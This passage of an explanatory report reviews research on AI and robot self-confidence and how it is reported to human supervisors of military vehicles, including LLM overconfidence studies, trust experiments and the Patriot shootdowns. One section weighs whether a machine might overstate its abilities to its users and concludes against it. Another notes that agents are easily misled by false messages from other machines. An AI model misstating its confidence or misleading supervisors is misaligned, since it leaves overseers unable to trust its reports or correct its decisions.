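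Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its internal calculations, which include a probability for each possible next word. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the probability of the most likely option as the model's confidence. A probe draws on more of the model's internal activity. Researchers record that activity across many tasks and train a simple classifier to predict from it which tasks the model will get right. Both methods need access that companies often withhold. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested only models with public weights because closed models do not provide the word probabilities. An army that rents a closed model may have to rely on the percentages the model states and on repeated attempts.

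These signals can disagree because they measure different things. If the assistant's map still shows a washed-out bridge, all 20 plans may cross it, giving 100 per cent agreement on a route that will fail. The assistant might state only 70 per cent confidence, because people who write about wartime deliveries seldom sound certain. If three roads are equally safe, the plans may split evenly among them, so agreement is low even though every plan would succeed.

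*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to other signals of their confidence, with a correlation of 0.086 (1 would be perfect). Signals from repeated attempts and from probes of the models' internal activity agreed moderately with each other in most tests. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) attributes the problem with stated confidence to a "readout failure", in which a model's internal activity tracks whether it is right but its stated confidence does not reflect this faithfully. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that forecasts events. Over 3,020 forecasts, the probabilities from a probe differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, and the model's stated probabilities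 by about 9.

Models' stated confidence does sometimes track their accuracy. When *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested models on football matches, their forecasts were right 50 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest stated confidence and 73 per cent in the group with the highest. How well models predict their own success also depends on what they are asked. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of how much effort a task would take predicted their success better than their confidence ratings did.

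Agreement among repeated attempts can also give false reassurance. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. The model's accuracy fell to 34 per cent when it was shown made-up answers, attributed to other AI agents, that all confidently supported the same wrong option. A planning assistant that reads messages from other machines could be just as easy to mislead, whether the false messages came from a fault or an enemy.

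### Before, during and after a task

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced the "probability that I know" and showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the idea from questions to multi-step tasks.

Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, which typically required changes to several files of a software project. For each attempt, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this copy could read the project's files but not run any code. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards the finished solution. In a further version, it was told to look for bugs in the solution before giving an estimate. The average estimates, in per cent, were as follows.

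| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

All but one of these averages are too high. If a supply vehicle with an 80 per cent threshold gave estimates like Gemini's before departure, it would set out almost every time. With a 22 per cent success rate, and if each failure did four times as much harm as a delivery did good, it would lose the value of 2.9 deliveries per trip on average.

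The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. Seeing the solution did not help and may have hurt, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, the estimate rose from 45 to 82 per cent after the reviewer saw a solution that in fact failed.

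The fall in estimates during the work gave little warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell on 97 per cent of tasks, and fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed. Looking for bugs lowered the final estimates, but GPT's fell about equally on successes and failures, so a simple correction of the numbers could have achieved as much.

Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. A supervisor who took their agreement as confirmation would usually have been misled.

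In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models attempt 499 programming tasks and estimate their own chance of success after every use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a test. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to complete than on tasks they failed, so an early rise was a better sign of success than high confidence near the end.

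Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in agents that search the web to answer hard questions. At the end of the search, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal did better than 0.60 on average, and even nine tenths of the way through, none reached 0.70. Early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agents later abandoned.

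The difference is probably related to what the agent can see when it finishes a task. A researcher who has found a page that matches every clue has much better evidence of being right than a reviewer who can read a program but not run it. Arrival at the outpost is also easy to recognise, but the supervisor needs a forecast before then.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks closer to a vehicle's. Each model controlled a simulated body in indoor scenes, using a first-person image and a written list of visible objects. The tasks ranged from waving to completing several household jobs in sequence. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid something the agent had achieved, without an error message, so the agent had to notice these problems from what it saw. If the task was to put a key on a table, for instance, picking up the key counted as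 progress and dropping it on the way counted as a step back.

The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and often failed to notice when they had lost progress. Their forecasts of the final result became more accurate as they worked, but in the later stages they overestimated how much they had already done by a larger margin. A supply vehicle would make a similar mistake if it counted a box as loaded just because its arm had made the loading movement. The models' confidence was still of some use, because it was higher on average when their judgements were correct.

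### Experience, training and newer models

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models become more cautious after failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and the model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. It could decline any contract, and it could see the results of those it had accepted. The model was able to complete half of the contracts, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting them all, and 50 cents per contract offered if it knew exactly which ones it could complete.

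Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, since its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and it became no better at telling which contracts it could complete. A supervisor who saw only those stated chances would have missed most of the change in its behaviour.

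The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. This suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected to its decisions, even when it is a poor guide to the model's ability, so correcting the estimates could improve the decisions. However, the researchers had switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment so that the models could not solve a task before estimating their chances. Models that reason first might choose differently.

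Developers can train agents directly to estimate their chances of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used the Brier score to reward a small agent for how closely its confidence at each step matched the eventual result. The tasks were simulated household jobs, text adventures and online shopping. On recorded attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In live runs of the household jobs, the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

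Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because long attempts are more likely to fail. A formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted the results of the household jobs and text adventures better than the trained agent did. Training still helped, since the agent's confidence remained informative after Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A vehicle with this ability might rate night trips as difficult but fail to detect that a particular night trip is going wrong.

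Newer models do not reliably judge themselves better. On 1,140 short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models. Models trained to reason at length were no better at judging themselves on the longer tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at predicting their own behaviour, such as whether they would flatter a user. The frontier models' predictions fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own, so they had probably learned how AI assistants behave in general.

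Larger models seem to judge their own abilities better, at least in one comparison. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a frontier model, GLM-5.2, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of completing computer tasks from their descriptions alone. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 73 per cent of the time and overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Tmax-9B succeeded 55 per cent of the time and overestimated by 22 points, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 42 per cent of the time and overestimated by 38. All three were slightly more overconfident on the harder set, as people tend to be on harder tasks.

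On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This is a bad result for military vehicles that must work without a radio link, because they are most likely to carry a small model like Qwen3.5-9B.

### Self-assessment in simulated nuclear crises

Almost all of these tasks are civilian. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the fullest record of language models assessing themselves in a conflict. In the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model first rated its own ability to forecast the opponent's moves, to judge the opponent's honesty and to reason about its own thinking. It then predicted the opponent's next action, with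 high, medium or low confidence, before choosing its own.

Payne scored the actions on a ladder from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Claude's predictions of the opponent's action missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the rungs are unevenly spaced. An error of 85 points covers most of the range of conventional warfare, but near the top of the ladder it is less than the distance between two threats. Claude came within 50 points in 66 per cent of its predictions, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent and Gemini in 51 per cent.

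Some of the self-assessments were perceptive, but in two cases the model described a weakness and went on acting as before. In one game GPT-5.2 wrote that it could "calibrate uncertainty" but had not turned this into better predictions. That was fair, since its opponents' actions were on average 43 points higher on the ladder than it predicted, and it lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models. In another game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

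Claude's record also shows that good forecasts can quickly stop being a reason for confidence. Against other models, it won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. On the second-to-last turn of one game, it judged that it was "close to total victory" and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. GPT-5.2 had been restrained in games without a deadline, but it became far more aggressive when time was running out and it faced defeat.

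Payne describes the models' self-awareness as credible, but quotations from the models can't establish this. The instructions required them to assess themselves, and a model can write convincing self-criticism whether or not it applies. A better test would be whether a model's predictions were more accurate on the turns when it rated its forecasting highly. The games show which model forecast best. Payne also collected the models' ratings of their own forecasting, but does not report how they compared with accuracy from turn to turn.

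*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes questioning Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, about the use of language models in wargames. Copilot's first answers were confident, but on further questioning it said that such models produce nonsense and struggle with complex scenarios. The later answer is accurate, but persistent questioning might have produced it whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence that Copilot can judge its own abilities.

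### What carries over to the field

The results apply most directly to a planning assistant, which reads documents and writes plans much as the tested agents did. A supervisor should expect the assistant to overestimate its chances of success, particularly on difficult tasks, and should not take a rise in its confidence after it finishes a plan as evidence that the plan is good. Having the assistant look for flaws before it gives an estimate takes little effort and will probably make the estimate more accurate. The supervisor can also use the assistant's confidence to decide which plans to check first, as long as it ranks plans better than chance.

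The size of a language model's error can't be used to correct a vehicle's estimate of its own abilities. The error varies widely between models even on the same tasks. Before attempting 100 hard programming tasks, models overestimated their chances of success by amounts ranging from about 35 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex to 77 for Gemini. A correction has to be based on the record of that model on that kind of task.

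A supervisor can learn little from a study of programming agents about the errors of a vehicle that runs a conventional planner, because those errors come from its map, its model of the enemy and its planner's shortcuts. But if a language model gives the planner its goals or explains its results, the language model's mistakes can enter the report. For example, the planner might calculate a 62 per cent chance of success, and the language model might describe the route as safe.

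Some of the remedies would also fail for a military vehicle. Li and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it. But a vehicle captured by a patrol cannot start again, so its supervisor needs a warning midway, the stage at which the research agents' signals were weak.

No published study appears to compare a language-model agent's estimates before departure with the results of real trips by an uncrewed vehicle. None of the studies described here includes an enemy who tampers with the evidence to raise the agent's confidence, though the experiment with invented answers suggests this could be easy. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their programming tasks, so it is unclear whether skilled people would have judged their own ability on those tasks more accurately.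 Developers have since released models stronger than most of those studied, and the newer models may judge themselves better or worse.

An army could collect much of the missing evidence in exercises. It would record the agent's estimate before every run, include runs with jamming and false messages, and send out some vehicles against the agent's advice. If the agent estimated an 80 per cent chance of success for each of 100 independent runs and the true rate was 70 per cent, the observed rate would usually fall between 61 and 79 per cent. So 100 runs would usually reveal an error of this size, which is common in these studies, but detecting a much smaller error would take many more.

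## Reporting self-confidence to a human supervisor

An autonomous vehicle's accurate estimate of its own competence is useful only if it leads the supervisor to a better decision. The report should help her rely on the vehicle when it is competent and step in when it is not. Raising her trust is a different aim, and a harmful one if the vehicle can't do the job.

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* describes reporting as a cycle in which the robot assesses its proficiency and communicates it, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot then works out what the person intends and values. An accurate report can still lead to a poor decision if the person misunderstands it. For example, if a vehicle reports a 72 per cent chance of arriving within the hour and the supervisor takes this as its chance of arriving at all,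 she may hold it back when it would have been only a few minutes late.

### Four forms of report

Suppose the vehicle has calculated the 72 per cent chance, two sensors on the northern road have sent no data since morning, and forecasters expect heavy rain. The vehicle could report its self-confidence as a number, a word, a list of reasons or a boundary.

| Form | The vehicle's report | What it helps the supervisor do | What it leaves out |
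|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 72 per cent chance of arriving within the hour | Compare the chance with a threshold | Why the chance is not higher |
| Word | Good confidence | Sort eight vehicles at a glance | How close the vehicle is to the next label |
| List of reasons | Two northern sensors silent; ford may be too deep | Choose what to check or change | How much each problem lowers the chance |
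| Stated boundary | Tested in light rain only; heavy rain forecast | See that the trip is outside tested conditions | The chance of success within those conditions |

If the machine reports its self-confidence as a number, the supervisor can apply whatever threshold the stakes call for. But according to Oktenli in *Military AI*, a figure of 87 per cent is informative in conditions where people have validated the system and almost meaningless in a case it has never encountered, and the supervisor sees the same figure on the screen either way.

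A word is quicker to read than a number, but its meaning depends on the cut-offs used. Two papers by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed use the same five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", with different cut-offs. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) sets the start of "very good" at seven eighths of the way up the scale. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) sets it at three quarters. A robot whose confidence was four fifths of the way up the scale would have reported "good" confidence under the 2022 scheme and "very good" confidence under the 2024 scheme.

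A list of reasons is the most useful form if the supervisor still has time to act, because she can ask the outpost about the ford or send someone to look at the sensors. However, it takes longer to read and includes only the problems the vehicle has detected, so a short list may mean either that the road is safe or that the vehicle has missed problems.

Oktenli objects to reporting a confidence score alone. He proposes that the score always come with the range of situations in which people validated the system, and with a sign of whether the present case is inside that range. For the supply vehicle, a sensible report would be "72 per cent in tested conditions; heavy rain is untested; main doubt, two silent sensors". The supervisor can read that in a few seconds and ask for more if she has time.

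There is little direct evidence about which form works better, so the choice rests mostly on arguments like these. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of experiments, found that researchers had expressed confidence in both words and numbers, but no study it covered had compared the two directly.

### Experiments on people shown a machine's confidence

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports encouraging results from an early experiment with two groups of 15 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a decision aid that helped to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated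 the aid's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse an initial response to the ice that wasn't working. A supervisor needs the same willingness to change plans when a vehicle's chances of success drop partway along its route.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested machine self-confidence itself, using the outcome score described earlier. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid containing debris, which knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself, and craters, which ended the task. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort. They began each task with five bonus points and lost all five for a failure, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for every move they steered. Steering thirty moves therefore lost them as many points as aborting, so they kept more points by relying on the robot when it could cross the grid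 alone.

Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence using one of the five labels. For some participants the software calculated the label from 100 simulated runs, and for others it picked the label at random. Participants who received calculated labels failed significantly less often with a report than without one. Conlon and colleagues call this effect moderate, but the test result they print implies a smaller one, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having a robot that drove well had an effect of about 0.36 on the same scale. Participants also aborted more often when they had a report. Aborting is the right choice if the robot would have fallen into a crater, but it still leaves the outpost without medicine.

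Participants steered more when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, and left more of the driving to it when the report was good. But they tended to follow these labels whether or not the labels were accurate. This is the study's most worrying result for a supervisor, because a vehicle that cannot assess itself may influence her as much as one that can.

The calculated labels raised participants' stated trust only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Good driving raised it a great deal. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar null result from earlier work. People's trust in an image classifier followed its accuracy and did not rise when they could see its confidence. Warmsley and colleagues suspect this was because people saw the classifier's output confidence, which is a poor guide to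 whether a classification is right.

Warmsley and colleagues compared two classifiers that were each right on 80 per cent of images. One used its output confidence to decide when to ask for help, and the other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Participants had five seconds per image to decide whether to take over. Trust was about 40 per cent higher and the team's performance about 5 per cent better with the second network. The result supports improving a machine's self-assessment before working on how to display it. However, only eight people took part in each of the two rounds, all recruited at the laboratory that ran the study. The classifiers also showed a score when they asked for help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the request.

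Confidence displays can also do harm. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for hidden enemy targets in simulated radar images shown for one second each. An automated aid then gave its confidence that a target was present. On clear images with no target, students wrongly reported a target 63 per cent of the time when the aid was 75 per cent confident, and 36 per cent of the time when they had no aid. On poor images with no target, the rates were 81 and 57 per cent.

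The aid was well calibrated, so this result is less bad than it looks. In each session, 6 of the 24 images with a 75 per cent rating had no target, compared with 12 of the 24 without an aid. The false-alarm rates therefore amount to about four false alarms in either case. Students who reported more targets when targets were more common were using the information sensibly. Whether they used it well enough depends on what happens after a target is reported, since a false alarm that sends out a second drone to look matters much less than one that leads someone to fire.

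A stronger sign of harm in the same experiment was that students gave the same confidence figure more weight when they were told the aid was better. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced system and others that it was obsolete, although targets were equally common at each confidence level for both groups. With poor images and 50 per cent confidence, the first group raised false alarms on 68 per cent of the empty images and the second on 58 per cent.

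Newer evidence weakly suggests that an AI's wrong advice does more harm when it is given confidently. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, people were right 53 per cent of the time when an AI's advice was correct, 45 per cent when it was wrong and given with low confidence, and 40 per cent when it was wrong and given with high confidence. The test for this added harm fell short of statistical significance. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so confidence may not explain the gap.

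### Keeping a report up to date

In Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's experiment, the robot reported its confidence once, before each short task. On a longer trip, such a report goes out of date. The 2024 study's method uses the surprise index described earlier to determine when the robot should recalculate its chances and report again. If its chances have improved, the supervisor may give the robot more freedom. Conlon and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real robots, but only a small demonstration included a human supervisor, so the method's effect on people's decisions is still largely unknown.

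Designers have to choose how surprising an observation must be to trigger a new report, and that choice determines how often the supervisor hears from the vehicles. Suppose each vehicle checks every ten seconds, and chance alone triggers a report on 1 per cent of checks. One vehicle would send 3.6 needless reports an hour, and eight would send 29, or about one every two minutes. The supervisor would probably stop reading them. A vehicle could instead recalculate its chance of arrival without sending a report, and interrupt her only if the result has crossed her threshold.

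### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft.

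On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence.

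The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

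*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had units put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire before someone took a second look. The second shootdown began on 2 April, when radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and shot it down, killing the pilot. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the official investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the public summary gave no further detail.

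Popular accounts tend to merge the Tornado and F/A-18 events. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* describes operators who took no action while the system prepared to fire, but the British inquiry found that the operators in the Tornado case launched the missile themselves. The Tornado is the clearer case of people deferring to a machine's classification, because in the F/A-18 case a person's order set off an automatic launch that he did not intend.

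A confidence score alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft met all the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a score of that match would have been high and given the crew another reason to fire. A list of reasons might have helped more. If the screen had shown that the classification depended on a flight path and a silent transponder, the crew might have considered that the target could be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real, and a crew trained to engage early might have fired anyway.

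A better score would have accounted for how few objects in the sky were hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A crew who knew this would have had reason to doubt an alarm even from a system that classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

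The army already had some of the evidence for such doubt. Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests, and that information about these problems did not reach operators' training or procedures. If somebody had entered that record into the system, a self-assessment that included past experience could have shown it on the crew's screen.

In the F/A-18 case, a report of low confidence in the false track could have given the officer a reason to hold back, if the system had detected the interference. It would not have corrected his mistake about the launchers. For that, he needed a warning that any launcher brought to ready would fire at once. Such a warning describes what the machine will do next rather than how well it can do it.

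The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley reports that the army also changed its training, and that trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications.

### Whether a machine should always report honestly

At the 2015 symposium, participants agreed that self-confidence could be a useful "shortcut" to building trust. That led them to ask whether a machine should always report it honestly, or whether deceiving users about its abilities could sometimes do good. Ahmed and colleagues recorded the question but gave no answer. Israelsen and colleagues later favored honesty, writing that they aimed to build machines that examine and communicate their limits "truthfully and objectively".

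Morale is one possible reason for a machine to overstate its chances. A medic about to ride in the supply vehicle may stay calmer, and work better on arrival, if it displays 90 per cent instead of 50. The experiment with seasick cadets suggests that unfounded confidence can sometimes help people. But the supervisor uses the same figure to decide whether the vehicle should leave. Suppose that three of every four reports of 90 per cent are accurate, and the true chance in the fourth case is 50 per cent. The trips then succeed 80 per cent of the time. If a failure is four times as bad as a delivery is good, sending the vehicle has no benefit on average, because the expected loss on the overstated trip cancels the expected gain on the other three. A commander can encourage the medic in other ways that leave the report accurate.

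When time is short, a machine can get its supervisor's attention with a clear recommendation instead of understating its confidence. Suppose a vehicle is about to enter a flooded ford and the supervisor has five seconds to stop it. A report of zero confidence would get her attention faster than a report of 55 per cent, but a recommendation to stop would work as quickly without misstating the estimate. The report can be both short and accurate, as long as the supervisor can get the rest when she has time.

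A machine can also mislead a supervisor by reporting its confidence only some of the time. Warmsley and colleagues describe a system that shows its confidence only when it predicts that doing so will improve a person's reliance. For example, it shows the figure when the machine will probably succeed and seeing the figure would make the person more likely to rely on the machine. Every figure shown may be accurate, and showing fewer of them reduces the person's workload. But a supervisor who does not know the rule may misread a blank display as good or bad news. Supervisors should know the rule and be able to call up the figure at any time.

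The enemy may also hear what the vehicle reports. If the vehicle says over open radio that its camera has failed, it would help the enemy patrol choose where to attack. The vehicle could instead encrypt its report, stay silent or broadcast a false one. Participants at another symposium in the same AAAI series, on deceptive machines, seemed unanimous that some forms of deception are permissible and even desirable in war and espionage. A false broadcast does not deceive the supervisor if she knows beforehand that it is false and gets the true figure another way.

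Keeping the two audiences apart is harder in practice, because friendly units that overhear the false report may act on it, and the supervisor may not have the code that shows which reports are real. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and the British inquiry thought the battery's poor communications might have made the codes harder to obtain. An army that used false reports would therefore need a safe default for supervisors without the code, such as disregarding every openly broadcast report.

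An enemy patrol can detect that a vehicle is transmitting even when its messages are encrypted. If the vehicle reports only when something surprises it, as in the 2024 method, the patrol can infer from a sudden transmission that the vehicle may be in difficulty. Sending encrypted messages of equal length on a fixed schedule would conceal this, but it would also give the enemy more transmissions from which to locate the vehicle.

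On balance, a machine should never mislead the people responsible for its task, even when it has good reason to mislead the enemy. If it does, someone has to answer for it. Ahmed and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense's law of war manual treats autonomous systems as weapons that cannot have obligations. On that view, the people who designed or approved the misleading report are responsible for the deception.

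### Who decides when the screen shows a score

Oktenli argues that a displayed score can transfer authority from the operator to the machine and, through it, to the people who built it. An operator who has seconds to decide and can't interpret the number usually goes along with it. A human is recorded as having approved the action, but in Oktenli's view the machine effectively made the decision and "the human supplied a signature". Nobody chose this transfer, and better training for operators would not reverse it.

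People in the Colorado experiment followed even random labels, which is some evidence for the first part of this argument. Designers also make choices that affect the result. If they raise the cut-off for "good" confidence from 70 to 75 per cent, the supply vehicle's 72 per cent becomes "fair", and a supervisor who sends only vehicles with good confidence will hold it at the gate, perhaps without ever learning that the designers' change reversed her decision.

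But a supervisor can rely on a report without giving up authority. A commander who cancels a flight because of a weather forecast has still made the decision, though she could not have produced the forecast herself. She knows roughly what it means and how often such forecasts are right, and she can decide that a mission is worth the risk. A supervisor likewise keeps her authority if she can set the threshold, ask for reasons, and refuse. She also needs time to do so, and the Patriot crew's one minute allowed little questioning.

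Withholding the score would not restore the supervisor's authority either. The vehicle would still calculate its chances and recommend a road, and the designers' threshold would still affect the recommendation, but she could no longer see how doubtful it was. People can also defer to a machine without seeing a number, as the Patriot crew did when they deferred to a symbol on a screen. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study did better with updated confidence information than with a general reliability figure. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that command systems should make uncertainty visible and preserve human judgement.

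The reply is convincing about bare recommendations, but it doesn't show that supervisors will use the information well. Pfaff cites a warning from John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Hawley, after more than 35 years of work with Patriot and similar systems, thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Accurate reports could make this worse, because a supervisor who has seen 99 high-confidence reports in a row prove right may not examine the hundredth.

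Oktenli proposes automatically reducing the machine's autonomy when conditions leave the validated range or its confidence falls below the level required for the stakes. The supply vehicle would then have to stop and ask its supervisor in heavy rain, however high its confidence score. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't remove the designers' influence, because somebody still has to define heavy rain and set the required confidence. The commanders who answer for the task should make those decisions, with the designers advising on what the vehicle can measure. The safeguard also needs a supervisor who can respond, and a jammed radio may leave the vehicle waiting on an exposed road.

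An army can test whether its supervisors check a machine's reports before approving them. In an exercise, it could plant 20 false reports of high confidence among 200 true ones, each with a sign of the error that an attentive person could find, such as a map dated before a flood. If supervisors approve 19 of the 20, their approval provides almost no protection against a machine that wrongly reports high confidence. The army would then have to give them more time or fewer vehicles to supervise, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
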